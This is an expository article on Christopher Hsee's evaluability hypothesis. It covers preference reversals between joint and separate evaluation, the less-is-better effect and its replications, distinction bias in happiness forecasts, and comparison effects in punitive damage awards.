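# Evaluability: why preferences reverse between separate and side-by-side judgment

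## Two music dictionaries: how comparison changes a preference

Evaluability is how well a person can tell, without a comparison, whether an attribute's value is good or bad. Anyone can tell that a torn cover on a book is bad, but few people can tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee used this difference to explain why people often prefer one option when they judge each alone and the other when they judge both together. *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation* (Lu and Hsee, 2018) reviews research on such reversals in hiring, consumer choice, moral judgment and health care.

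The music dictionaries come from the first study in the 1996 paper. Both were second-hand and dated from 1993. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and was like new except for a torn cover. Hsee asked 116 students at two Chicago universities to imagine that they were music majors looking for a dictionary in a used book store and planning to spend between $10 and $50. Each student randomly received one of three questionnaires. One described both dictionaries, and students said how much they would pay for each. The other two each described only one of the dictionaries, supposedly the only one in the store, and students said how much they would pay for it.

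Students who saw both dictionaries offered an average of $27 for the one with 20,000 entries and $19 for the cleaner one with 10,000. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more for the smaller one, an average of $24 compared with $20 for the larger.

In joint evaluation, the same person judges two or more options side by side. In separate evaluation, a person judges one option alone, and in experiments different people usually judge each option. These are the two evaluation modes. A joint-separate reversal occurs when people prefer one option in joint evaluation and the other in separate evaluation, on the same response scale. For the dictionaries, that scale was willingness to pay, the highest price a person says they would pay. Everyday decisions often fall somewhere between the two modes. For example, a buyer who views houses one at a time still remembers the previous house. *Preference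 Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) therefore describes the modes as the ends of a continuum.

Psychologists already knew of a different kind of preference reversal. In the classic experiments, people choose between two gambles, one with a high payoff and a low chance of winning, the other with a low payoff and a high chance. They also state the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Many choose the gamble with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger payoff. The usual explanation is that people give an attribute more weight when they answer on the same scale, so dollar payoffs affect a dollar price more than a choice. That cannot explain the reversal with the dictionaries, because every student answered in dollars.

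A closer precursor is a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbor over the money from a vacant lot between their houses, and judged possible settlements. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw the two together, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Both tasks concerned how acceptable a settlement was, but people made a choice in one and gave ratings in the other. The dictionary study used the same task in both conditions.

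### The hypothesis and the direction it predicts

Suppose one option is better on an attribute that is hard to evaluate alone, and the other is better on an attribute that is easy to evaluate alone. Hsee hypothesized that the hard attribute affects people's judgments less when they evaluate the options separately than when they evaluate them side by side, while the easy attribute affects them more.

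The evaluability explanation is that a student who sees only one dictionary has no idea whether 10,000 or 20,000 entries is good. The number of entries therefore has little effect on the difference between the two groups' prices, which depends mostly on the condition of the cover. When both descriptions are on one page, anybody can see that one dictionary has twice as many entries as the other. The comparison makes the number easier to judge, but it helps much less with the cover, which students could already judge on its own.

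The hypothesis therefore predicts that if preferences reverse, people will favor the option that is better on the hard attribute in joint evaluation, and the option that is better on the easy attribute in separate evaluation. A reversal the other way would count against the hypothesis. Not every such pair produces a reversal, because people may prefer the option that is better on the easy attribute even when they see both.

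Hsee concluded that a manufacturer should run comparative advertisements if its product beats a rival's on a hard-to-evaluate attribute but loses on an easy-to-evaluate one. The rival should advertise its own product without the comparison.

The neighbor dispute fits the same account. It is hard to say whether $600 is a good settlement in a dispute of this kind, but easy to see that the neighbor is getting more. An unpublished 1993 study by Lowenthal also fits. People voted for a candidate who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanor conviction over one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record, but they rated the clean candidate higher when they judged the two separately. These are explanations after the fact, though, and once a result is known, it is easy to decide which attribute must have been hard to evaluate. The remaining three studies of 1996 were meant to avoid this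 problem.

### Programmers, televisions and CD changers

The dictionary study has a weakness. The easy attribute was yes-or-no (torn or not) and the hard one was a quantity, so people who judge a single option may just pay more attention to qualities than to numbers. Hsee therefore made both attributes numerical in his second study. Later consumer research often has the same problem. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, the easy attribute in that research is often a quality and the hard one is almost always a number.

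Hsee asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine owning a consulting firm and hiring a programmer for a computer language called KY, at an expected salary of $20,000 to $40,000 a year. Both candidates had computer science degrees from the students' own university. One had a grade average of 4.9 on the university's 5-point scale and had written 10 KY programs in the past two years. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students knew how good a 4.9 was but didn't have the same sense for the number of KY programs. This time Hsee checked, using a scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"). Students who had judged a single candidate averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs.

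Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, who had written 70 programs, than to the one with high grades ($33,200 against $31,200). Among students who saw only one candidate, the one with high grades was offered more ($32,700 against $26,800). The preference reversed as predicted, with both grades and experience given as numbers.

A stronger test keeps the same pair of options and changes only how easy one attribute is to evaluate. If the hypothesis is right, this should make the reversal appear or disappear. The third study used two 20-inch televisions and 98 University of Chicago students. Television A was rated 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and television B was rated 40 for clarity and 18 for warranty. When students knew only that higher ratings were better, there was no reversal. They were willing to pay more for A in joint evaluation, and A was still slightly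 ahead in separate evaluation. When students learned that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months, A stayed ahead in joint evaluation, but B moved ahead in separate evaluation.

The same students answered both parts, always in the same order, so some of the change could come from answering a second time. In the fourth study, Hsee gave the two versions to different people, 202 in total. That study also worked in the opposite direction, starting with one attribute that was hard to evaluate and one that was easy, then making the hard one easier.

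The products were two CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One held 5 CDs and had a total harmonic distortion of .003%, and the other held 20 CDs and had a distortion of .01%. All students learned that distortion measures sound quality and that less is better. In half of the conditions, students also read one sentence saying that distortion in most CD changers on the market ranges from .002% at best to .012% at worst.

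That sentence lets a person judge either machine without seeing the other. The range is .010 of a percentage point wide, and a rating of .003% is .009 from the worst value, so it lies nine tenths of the way from worst to best. A rating of .01% is only .002 from the worst, or two tenths of the way. Both ratings look like tiny amounts of distortion on their own, but to someone who knows the range, the first machine seems nearly as good as any on the market and the second seems close to the worst.

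Hsee and colleagues give the mean prices:

| Information about distortion | Evaluation mode | 5 CDs, .003% distortion | 20 CDs, .01% distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range | Joint | $228 | $204 |
| No range | Separate | $212 | $256 |
| Range given | Joint | $222 | $186 |
| Range given | Separate | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared when students were told the range of distortion ratings. Most of the change came from the 20-disc machine in separate evaluation, where its price fell by $79 once people could tell that its sound was poor. The 5-disc machine's price rose by just $10. The students' own reports changed less than the prices did. When asked whether they had any idea how good the distortion rating was, their average answer rose from 1.98 to 2.53 on the four-point scale, still well below the 3.22 for disc capacity. Apparently the reversal can disappear even if one attribute remains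 harder to evaluate than the other.

The last two studies also bear on a rival explanation, the prominence principle. Psychologists had proposed it to explain why preferences reverse between choosing an option and filling in a missing value to make two options equal. Applied to separate and side-by-side judgment, it would mean that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they compare options. This could explain the first two studies, since a dictionary's entries matter more than its cover, and experience may matter more than grades for a programming job. It does not easily explain the CD changer study, where telling people the usual range of distortion removed the reversal, even though this information should not change how much they care about sound relative to capacity.

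Hsee did not expect evaluability to explain every case. In a 1993 study by Irwin and colleagues, people would pay more for cleaner air in Denver than for a better video recorder when they compared the two, but more for the recorder when they priced each alone. Air and video recorders share no attributes, so there is no obvious trade-off between an attribute that is hard to evaluate and one that is easy. Lu and Hsee list other possible explanations for preference reversals in general, including a conflict between what people want and what they think they should want, and a division between fast and deliberate thinking.

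### How firm the reversals are

Summaries of the 1996 paper tend to report the mean prices and leave out a weakness in the statistics. To test for a reversal, Hsee took the price gap between the two options in joint evaluation, subtracted the gap in separate evaluation, and asked whether the result differed from zero by more than chance would produce. For the dictionaries the gap was $8 in favor of the larger one in joint evaluation and $4 in favor of the smaller one in separate evaluation, a swing of $12. The swing passed easily in all four studies; the least certain of them had a p-value below .01. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none, and psychologists conventionally want it under .05.)

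A large swing doesn't always mean that the preference reversed, though. If students in separate evaluation had priced the dictionaries equally, the swing would still have been $8, and possibly significant. Showing a reversal requires a clear preference in each mode, and none of the four studies has both. In separate evaluation, the preference had a p-value of .1 for the dictionaries and .12 for the televisions. In joint evaluation, it had a p-value of .1 for the programmers and .06 for the CD changers. All four of these weaker preferences are in the direction a reversal requires, which is some evidence for one. Still, the studies give much stronger support to the claim that comparison shifts the weight of attributes than to the claim that the preference between any particular pair of options reverses.

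The one close replication of a study from the paper came out the same way. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the programmer study with 896 Americans recruited online. Theirs was a Registered Report, which means a journal accepted the plan of the study before they collected data. They raised the salaries to present-day levels, in steps of $10,000. In separate evaluation, the candidate with the high grades again received about one step more. The effect size d, the difference between two means in units of standard deviation, was 0.46, against 1.28 in the original. In joint evaluation, that candidate's lead almost disappeared (d = 0.05), but the preference did not reverse.

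Wong and Feldman count this as a successful replication with weaker effects, and remark that the original reversal was not significant. That is right about the joint preference in 1996, but the shift in preference between separate and joint judgment was highly significant. In Wong and Feldman's data, almost all of the change was in the experienced candidate's salary, a pattern they do not dwell on. It rose from 3.89 steps up the scale when the candidates were judged separately to 4.80 when they were judged side by side, while the salary of the candidate with high grades barely moved, from 4.94 to 4.90. In 1996, too, most of the change was in the experienced candidate's salary. The hypothesis implies this pattern, since seventy programs look impressive next to ten, while a grade average of 4.9 is easy to judge without a comparison.

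It is unclear why the experienced candidate no longer came out ahead. Wong and Feldman mention that some people may have been confused because American grades now usually go up to 4 rather than 5, but think it more likely that tastes in programmers have changed since the 1990s.

There appears to be no direct replication of the dictionary study. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1990s*, a list from a public database of replications, has no entry for the 1996 paper, though it has two for Hsee's 1998 paper on the related less-is-better effect, in which people who judge options separately place a higher value on the one that is worth less. The list is weak evidence because it also omits the rerun of the programmer study, and FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* warns that the database is incomplete. But the best-known example of the evaluability effect seems to rest on 116 students and a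 preference in separate evaluation that could be due to chance.

### What makes an attribute easy to evaluate

The explanation so far depends on knowing which attributes are hard to evaluate. In 1996 Hsee speculated that the difficulty depends on how much a person knows about the distribution of an attribute's values, such as the best and the worst. Without that knowledge, the person cannot tell how a given value compares with the others.

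Hsee and colleagues tested the idea with single options and no trade-off at all. They asked 294 students to act as admissions officers and rate a foreign applicant, Jane, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Jane had taken an exam in her own country, and each student saw one of four scores. A third of the conditions said nothing about the distribution of scores. Another third gave the average, 1,250, and the rest gave the worst and best scores, 1,100 and 1,400. These were the mean ratings:

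| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distribution | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no information rated all four scores about the same, and no two ratings differed reliably. Students who knew the average rated scores below 1,250 as poor and scores above it as good, but barely distinguished between the two scores on each side. Only the students who knew both ends of the range told all four scores apart. The gap between the lowest and highest ratings was 0.71 with no information, 2.28 with the average, and 5.26 with the range, although Jane's scores were the same in all three conditions.

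A person can understand an attribute's unit without knowing how its values are distributed. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveler who learns that a hotel room in a foreign country costs $50 a night. The traveler knows what $50 is, but not whether it is a good price there. A local would know, so the same attribute can be hard for one person to evaluate and easy for another. Yes-or-no attributes tend to be easy for everyone, because a person who sees one of the two values already knows the other.

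In 2010 Hsee and Zhang widened the hypothesis into general evaluability theory, which explains when people are sensitive to the size of an attribute, whether or not their preferences reverse. Two of the three factors that Lu and Hsee name are evaluation mode and knowledge. Evaluation mode matters because 10,000 entries is easier to judge beside 20,000 than alone. Knowledge can make a comparison unnecessary. The students who learned the usual range of distortion could judge a CD changer without seeing a second one.

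The third factor, which was not in the 1996 paper, is whether people have an inherent sense of an attribute or must learn to value it. Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Deal on Happiness?* describes interviews in which Hsee and several coworkers asked residents of 31 Chinese cities about the temperature of their homes in winter and the value of their jewelry. The preference for warmth is inherent, so people can tell that a room is cold without comparing it to another. The taste for expensive jewelry is learned, and the interviews suggest that the happiness people get from such things depends heavily on context.

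## Ice cream, dinnerware and baseball cards: when less is valued more

A student who prefers the cleaner dictionary gives up 10,000 entries for an intact cover, which can be a reasonable trade. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) removed this tradeoff by using options where one was worth more than the other. The less-is-better effect still appeared when people judged the options separately.

Psychologists had seen similar effects before. In 1995, Medvec, Madey and Gilovich found that silver medalists were often less happy than bronze medalists just after winning. The silver medalists thought of the gold they had nearly won, while the bronze medalists thought of how they had nearly won nothing. In a 1992 study by Birnbaum and colleagues, people could value a 5% chance of $96, and otherwise nothing, more highly than the same chance of $96 and otherwise $24. Hsee looked for the effect in cases without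 a gamble or a near miss.

He first asked 83 students to imagine that they were about to study abroad and that a friend had given them a goodbye gift. For some, the gift was a $55 wool coat from a store where coats cost between $50 and $500. For others, it was a $45 wool scarf from a store where scarves cost between $5 and $50. The students rated the friend's generosity from 0 to 6, and the average was 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat. Students who imagined getting the scarf were also happier with their gift and even thought it was more expensive.

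Hsee acknowledged that a scarf might be more useful than a coat, but argued that generosity should depend only on what the giver spent. That is debatable, because a friend who buys one of the best scarves in the store may seem to have tried harder than one who buys one of the cheapest coats. His other studies avoid this problem by using pairs in which one option contains more of what the buyer wants.

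In one of Hsee's studies, 69 students imagined buying Häagen-Dazs from a vendor on a Chicago beach. One vendor put 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, and the other put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. Each student saw a drawing of one serving or of both, with the amounts written out, and said how much they would pay. Because buyers rarely know how many ounces they are getting, Hsee repeated the study with 98 students and life-size drawings without measurements. This time the larger serving exactly filled its cup, and the smaller one rose above the rim.

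The last study was about a clearance sale of dinnerware, in a store where sets normally cost between $30 and $60. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had 40 pieces, of which 31 were intact. The 104 students offered more for the smaller set if they saw only one, and more for the larger set if they saw both. These are the mean prices in the three studies:

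| Options | Evaluation mode | Option with more | Option with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, 8 oz and 7 oz | Separate | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| Ice cream, 8 oz and 7 oz | Joint | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, drawings only | Separate | $1.80 | $2.23 |
| Ice cream, drawings only | Joint | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware, 31 and 24 intact pieces | Separate | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| Dinnerware, 31 and 24 intact pieces | Joint | $32.03 | $29.70 |

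In all three studies, the preference was statistically significant in both separate and side-by-side judgment. This was not true of any of the four 1996 studies, so the evidence for a true reversal, rather than just a shift, is stronger here than for the dictionaries.

### A value, a reference and the relation between them

Hsee describes every option in these pairs by a value of concern, X, which is what the buyer should care about, and a reference, R, with which people compare it. In each pair, one option, H, has a higher value than the other, L (X<sub>H</sub> > X<sub>L</sub>). But H falls short of its own reference (X<sub>H</sub> < R<sub>H</sub>), while L exceeds its own (X<sub>L</sub> > R<sub>L</sub>). In the ice cream example, H is 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup and L is 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup.

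Few people can tell whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see that a cup is overfull. In separate evaluation, how full the cup is therefore has more influence on the price than the amount of ice cream does. People judge the gifts against the range of prices in the store. The coat is about 1% of the way up its range and the scarf almost 90% of the way up. In joint evaluation, the other option becomes the most convenient reference, so people compare 8 ounces with 7 and focus less on the cups.

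Preferences can reverse even when only one option differs from its reference. In the study with drawings, only the smaller serving differed. With the dinnerware, only the larger set did, because its 31 intact pieces fell short of 40. The prices also fit this analysis, though Hsee does not point this out. In both studies, the price of the option that differed from its reference changed more between separate and joint evaluation. From separate to joint evaluation, the price of the overfull serving fell by 42 cents, while the price of the level one rose by 22 cents. The price of the set with broken pieces rose by $8.78, while the price of the intact set fell by $2.99.

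By the same reasoning, Hsee expects the effect to be weak among people in the ice cream business. They know what 8 ounces is worth without looking at the cup, so they may well offer more for the larger serving even when they see it alone. The effect should also be unlikely if both options compare with their references in a similar way, for example if both cups are overfull.

Hsee also drew practical advice from the results. A speaker who expects an audience of 50 should book a room with 50 seats or fewer, because the same audience would make a large room look empty. A box of 24 exquisite chocolates will probably make a better impression than the same 24 chocolates boxed with 16 low-quality candies.

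### Baseball cards and experienced traders

Hsee's students priced imaginary goods. In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, List (2002) studied the question through a field experiment in the sports card market, with a design similar to the chocolates example. One package held 10 valuable baseball cards, and the other held 10 valuable cards plus 3 less valuable ones.

Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's summary of the result. Inexperienced traders would pay more for the package of 10 when they judged the packages separately, but more for the package of 13 when they judged them together. Experienced traders also showed a reversal, but a "less stark" one.

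Economists have considerable evidence that market experience reduces some anomalies. Most of it concerns the gap between what people demand to sell something and what they would pay to buy it. List's result suggests that the less-is-better effect is harder to remove, and it only partly fits Hsee's expectation about experts. The effect was smaller among people who knew the market, as he would predict, but someone who knows what baseball cards are worth should not need a second package to see that three more cards add value. Perhaps knowing the price of single cards doesn't make an odd bundle easy to price, or perhaps a few poor cards make the whole package look worse even to an expert.

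### What replicated and what did not

The scarf and coat study now has the most evidence behind it. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated it in *Many Labs 2*, a project that tested 28 published effects in samples from many countries. They adjusted the prices for inflation and converted them to local currencies where dollars would be unfamiliar. Among 7,646 people, the giver of the scarf averaged 5.50 for generosity and the giver of the coat 4.61. The effect size d was 0.78, slightly larger than the original 0.69. The project did not reproduce every effect it tested. Another, from a 2001 paper that Hsee co-wrote, came out slightly in the opposite direction from the original.

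That study involves only separate evaluation, so it cannot show whether preferences reverse. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's four studies with 403 people, leaving out the version with unlabeled drawings. They registered their plan before collecting data. For joint evaluation they report dz, which is the average difference between two answers from the same person, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The ranges in parentheses show the uncertainty of each estimate:

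| Study | Less is better, separate (d): 1998 | Less is better, separate (d): 2023 | More is better, joint: 1998 | More is better, joint (dz): 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 (0.72 to 1.26) | – | – |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 (0.07 to 0.56) | 0.92 | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.02) | 0.37 | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) |

In separate evaluation, people put a higher value on the option with less in all three studies, although the effect for ice cream was less than half its original size. The preference for more in joint evaluation was weaker. It held for the ice cream, but the estimate for the dinnerware was close to zero, and its range included zero.

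A 2025 SIPS talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, discussed this mismatch. The speaker, one of the replicators, called the less-is-better effect the surprising part of Hsee's finding and the preference for more the obvious part. The speaker argued that if only the surprising part replicates, the proposed mechanism may be wrong.

The argument has some force. On Hsee's account, people offer too little for the larger dinnerware set because they have nothing to compare it with. When they see both descriptions, they can tell that the larger set contains everything in the smaller one plus seven more intact pieces. If they still won't pay more for it, perhaps the lack of a comparison doesn't explain the low offers, and people just dislike sets with broken pieces.

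But a simple dislike of broken dishes does not fit the results, because it should put the smaller set ahead whether people see one set or both. In the replication, the smaller set was clearly ahead in separate evaluation, but its lead disappeared when people saw both sets. Comparison evidently changed how people valued the sets, and the evaluability hypothesis is mainly about that change. Wong and Feldman found the same pattern when they repeated the programmer study.

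The dinnerware result does count against a stronger prediction in the 1998 paper, that people who see both options will recognize which is worth more and price them accordingly. The choice of dishes may partly explain this. The larger set adds six intact cups and one intact saucer, but also nine broken pieces to throw away, so it isn't obvious that anyone should pay more for it. Even in 1998 the students offered only $2.33 more for the larger set, and the range for that effect (0.02 to 0.72) barely excluded zero. An additional ounce of ice cream is a clearer improvement, and the preference for more ice cream did replicate. The talk's conclusion is therefore too strong, although some rival explanations also predict a shift between separate and side-by-side judgment.

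Young children don't seem to prefer the larger of two sets even when they can compare them. In an experiment published in 2023, children aged 3 to 9 chose between a larger set of lower quality and a smaller set of higher quality, shown side by side. They preferred the smaller set throughout. The researchers concluded that young children rely on a set's salient features in joint evaluation, whereas adults rely on quantity. If so, seeing both options is not enough to make someone prefer the larger set; they must also use the comparison. But the children only judged the sets together, so the experiment cannot show whether the comparison changed their preferences. The children may also care more about quality than adults do.

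### Whether the effect is an error

Hsee did not think that anyone had knowingly violated the principle of dominance, which forbids preferring an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. The students who offered an average of $32.69 for 24 intact pieces had never heard of the larger set. Only the experimenter could see that another group had offered less for the larger set. Students who saw both sets offered more for the larger one.

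Even so, the two groups' answers violate procedure invariance, a standard norm of rational choice that requires different ways of asking for a preference to produce the same ranking. Hsee took his results as further evidence that people construct their preferences on the spot, from whatever comparison is available. He also thought that how full a cup looks is no reason to pay more. Unequal pay can affect a person's standing among colleagues, so it is reasonable to care about it when considering a job offer, but an overfull cup has no significance beyond the amount of ice cream in it.

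The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that this inconsistency doesn't show that people have made an error. Procedure invariance makes sense only if people have the same information in every condition. In these experiments they don't, because each option they see is evidence about what is normal. People who know nothing about KY programs and see only one applicant can reasonably guess that that applicant's number, whether 10 or 70, is typical. Either applicant then seems about average in experience, so people set the salary by grades. People who see both applicants will guess that the typical number is somewhere in between, so the one who has written 10 programs seems below average and the one who has written 70 seems above it.

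Sher and McKenzie tested this in 2014 with a similar pair of applicants. Some participants judged one applicant and others judged both, and all of them then estimated what low, average and high levels of programming experience would be among candidates for the job. Their estimates depended heavily on which applicants they had seen. Sher and McKenzie then gave each person's estimates, as background information, to someone in a second group. Everyone in the second group judged only one applicant, but the salaries they offered showed the same reversal. So the inferences people draw about typical experience are enough to produce the reversal, though other factors may also contribute when people judge applicants in the ordinary way.

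Sher and McKenzie's account is close to Hsee's, and both can explain the earlier results for the CD changers and Jane's exam scores. But Hsee thinks people who see a number alone have no idea whether it is good, while Sher and McKenzie think people assume it is about normal, which is sensible when they have nothing else to go on.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, make a similar case about framing effects, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. They argue that this case extends to procedure invariance. They report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that arguments for and against the norm of responding the same way have little effect on their views.

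Lu and Hsee also list the idea of options as information among the explanations of the less-is-better effect, but it fits some of these cases better than others. It can explain the ice cream result if people also treat the cup as information. A 10-ounce cup suggests that the vendor normally serves about 10 ounces, so 8 ounces looks like a short serving, while 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup looks generous. The experiment with the applicants did not test that inference.

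The account explains less about the scarf and the coat, the best-replicated case. The students already knew the range of prices in the store, so they learned nothing new from the gift about what was normal. They may instead have drawn a reasonable conclusion about the friend, but that is a different explanation. Lu and Hsee mention another explanation, which distinguishes comparisons within a category from comparisons between categories and seems to fit this case.

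A buyer might suspect that a dinnerware set with nine broken pieces had been handled roughly, but the description said that all the plates and bowls were in good condition. This kind of inference explains the card traders' behavior even less well. Traders who know the market better have less to learn from a package, so the reversal should shrink with experience and eventually disappear. It was smaller among List's experienced traders, but it had not disappeared. As long as such buyers see one package at a time, a seller could get a better price by removing the three cheapest cards.

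## Happiness forecasts, punitive damages and hiring: when comparison helps and when it misleads

Hsee argued in 1998 that whether people should compare options depends on their purpose. Joint evaluation is a better guide to which option is objectively worth more. For example, a buyer who sees both packages of baseball cards is less likely to overpay for the smaller one. But separate evaluation often predicts better how an option will feel to the person who ends up with it, since a house hunter, for instance, compares several houses but then lives in only one.

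### Predicting happiness

Hsee and Zhang's *Distinction Bias* (2004) describes a mistake that this change of mode can cause. People who are comparing options tend to overestimate how much a difference between them will matter to someone who experiences only one, a tendency called distinction bias. One example is a choice between an interesting job that pays $60,000 a year and a tedious one that pays $70,000. The extra $10,000 looks important when the offers are side by side. But a person who takes the tedious job will feel the tedium every day and will seldom think about the lower salary of the job they turned down.

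Distinction bias means that when people compare two amounts of something, they expect the difference to affect their happiness more than it does when they have only one of the amounts. Hsee and Zhang argue that expected happiness rises steadily with the amount, because people can easily rank amounts that they see together. People who see only one amount can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad, so their happiness jumps at some reference point and changes little on either side.

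The bias should therefore appear when both amounts are on the same side of the reference point, as with winning $2,000 or $4,000 in a casino, but not when they are on opposite sides, as with winning or losing $1,000. Hsee and Zhang call the first a quantitative difference and the second a qualitative one. The reference point need not be zero. For an investor who knows that the average return on stocks was 11%, the difference between a return of 2% and one of 20% is qualitative.

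In their first study, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, from 1 to 9. Others saw only one of the figures. These were the mean ratings:

| Evaluation mode | 0 copies | 80 copies | 160 copies | 240 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
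| Separate | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected to be 5.20 points happier with 240 sales than with 80, but the difference was only 0.72 points when students each judged a single figure. Those who compared the figures underestimated the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies, putting it at 1.68 points, compared with 4.96 in separate evaluation. Eighty sales look disappointing next to 240, but someone who sees only that number is likely to consider it a success.

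Hsee and Zhang also ran a version in which a professor gave the book an A, B, C or D. The ratings were almost identical in separate and side-by-side judgment, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts for a scale that students know well.

Nobody in these studies sold a book, and students who rate four outcomes on one scale may spread out their answers just to show which they prefer. Hsee and Zhang therefore tested real experiences with 360 students, using lists of 10 or 25 words that were either negative, such as "hatred", or positive, such as "love". Students who compared all four lists predicted that reading 25 negative words would feel worse than reading 10 (3.33 against 4.00), and that reading 25 positive words would feel better than reading 10 (6.73 against 6.03). But among students who actually read a list, its length made no reliable difference to how they felt. The averages were 4.64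 for 25 negative words and 4.62 for 10, and 6.27 for 25 positive words and 6.69 for 10. The students who compared lists did predict the difference between negative and positive words about correctly.

Other students predicted how they would feel after reading one list, without knowing about the others. Their predictions were close to the answers of students who actually read a list, so the wrong predictions seem to come from comparing lists rather than from a lack of experience.

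Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated both studies with 824 people recruited online. The poetry results replicated, but the word results did not, because people who compared the lists did not consistently overpredict the effect of length. The difference may be partly because the new participants copied and pasted the words, while the original students read them. Still, the word study was the one that tested a real task, while the poetry study concerned imagined sales. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* lists no other replication.

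The best evidence that the bias affects real choices comes from a study by Hsee and Zhang that Anvari and colleagues did not repeat. It involved 243 students in China and two tasks. Students could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some students chose a task for themselves, some chose for fellow students who would never learn of the alternative, and the rest received a task without any choice.

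In both groups of choosers, 65% picked writing about a failure and getting the larger chocolate. Yet among students who had no choice, those who wrote about a failure rated the experience at −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4, while those who wrote about a success rated it at 2.41. The students without a choice enjoyed the small chocolate about as much as the large one.

Most people apparently mispredicted which task would be more pleasant, rather than knowingly choosing the less pleasant one to get more chocolate. When Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students which of the two writing tasks would make other people happier, 66% named the failure task with the large chocolate. In another study by Hsee and Zhang, people did choose against their own predictions. Most chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, even though most expected to enjoy the heart more.

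### Punishing different kinds of harm

Unlike someone choosing a job or a chocolate, a court should treat similar wrongs alike, and nobody can check that by looking at one case. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) studied punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation that punish a defendant. American juries usually judge one case at a time, and the law bars lawyers from telling them about awards in other cases.

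Sunstein and colleagues argue that people judge a case mainly against others of the same kind. Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Similarly, a business fraud may deserve a heavy penalty compared with other frauds. But when people see it next to a case where a child was hurt, they also consider that physical injury is generally worse than financial loss.

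To test this, they recruited 1,035 people in a Texas county who were eligible for jury service. Each person read about a company that had caused either an injury or a financial loss, and judged that case by itself. They then read about a harm of the other kind, compared the two, and judged the new case on the same scale. In one pair, one company's childproof safety cap failed and a child was hospitalized, while the other company sold repainted cars as new. Every company had annual profits of around $150 million, and every victim had already won $500,000 in compensation. Two thirds of the participants set an amount in dollars, and the others rated how severe the punishment should be.

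The median award for an injury, averaged over three cases, was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Awards for financial harm did not change significantly, so a general increase in generosity does not explain the difference. Severity ratings shifted in the same direction as the injury awards.

The participants also judged public causes, with similar results. According to Conversable Economist, people who saw only one cause would pay about the same to detect skin cancer in farm workers as to protect dolphin breeding grounds. When they compared the two, they would pay far more for the farm workers. This account can also explain the reversal with Denver's air and the video recorder, which evaluability does not easily explain.

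Comparison does not solve another problem that Sunstein and colleagues describe. In an earlier study, they found that a simple formula predicted punitive awards well:

punishment in dollars = outrageousness of the behavior × severity of the harm × translation factor

People largely agree on the first two terms, at least for harms of the same kind. They have no shared sense of the translation factor, which is how many dollars a given degree of outrage is worth. Mock juries hearing the same case sometimes made awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more. Seeing a second case can help a jury decide which defendant should pay more, but not whether the amounts should be in the thousands or the millions.

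The same two problems affect fines set by legislators and agencies. In 2001, the maximum fine for a serious violation of American workplace safety rules was $7,000, while illegally importing a wild bird could cost $25,000. Within each set of rules, worse violations generally carried higher fines. Sunstein and colleagues think the gap arose partly from lobbying and partly because nobody had compared the fines side by side.

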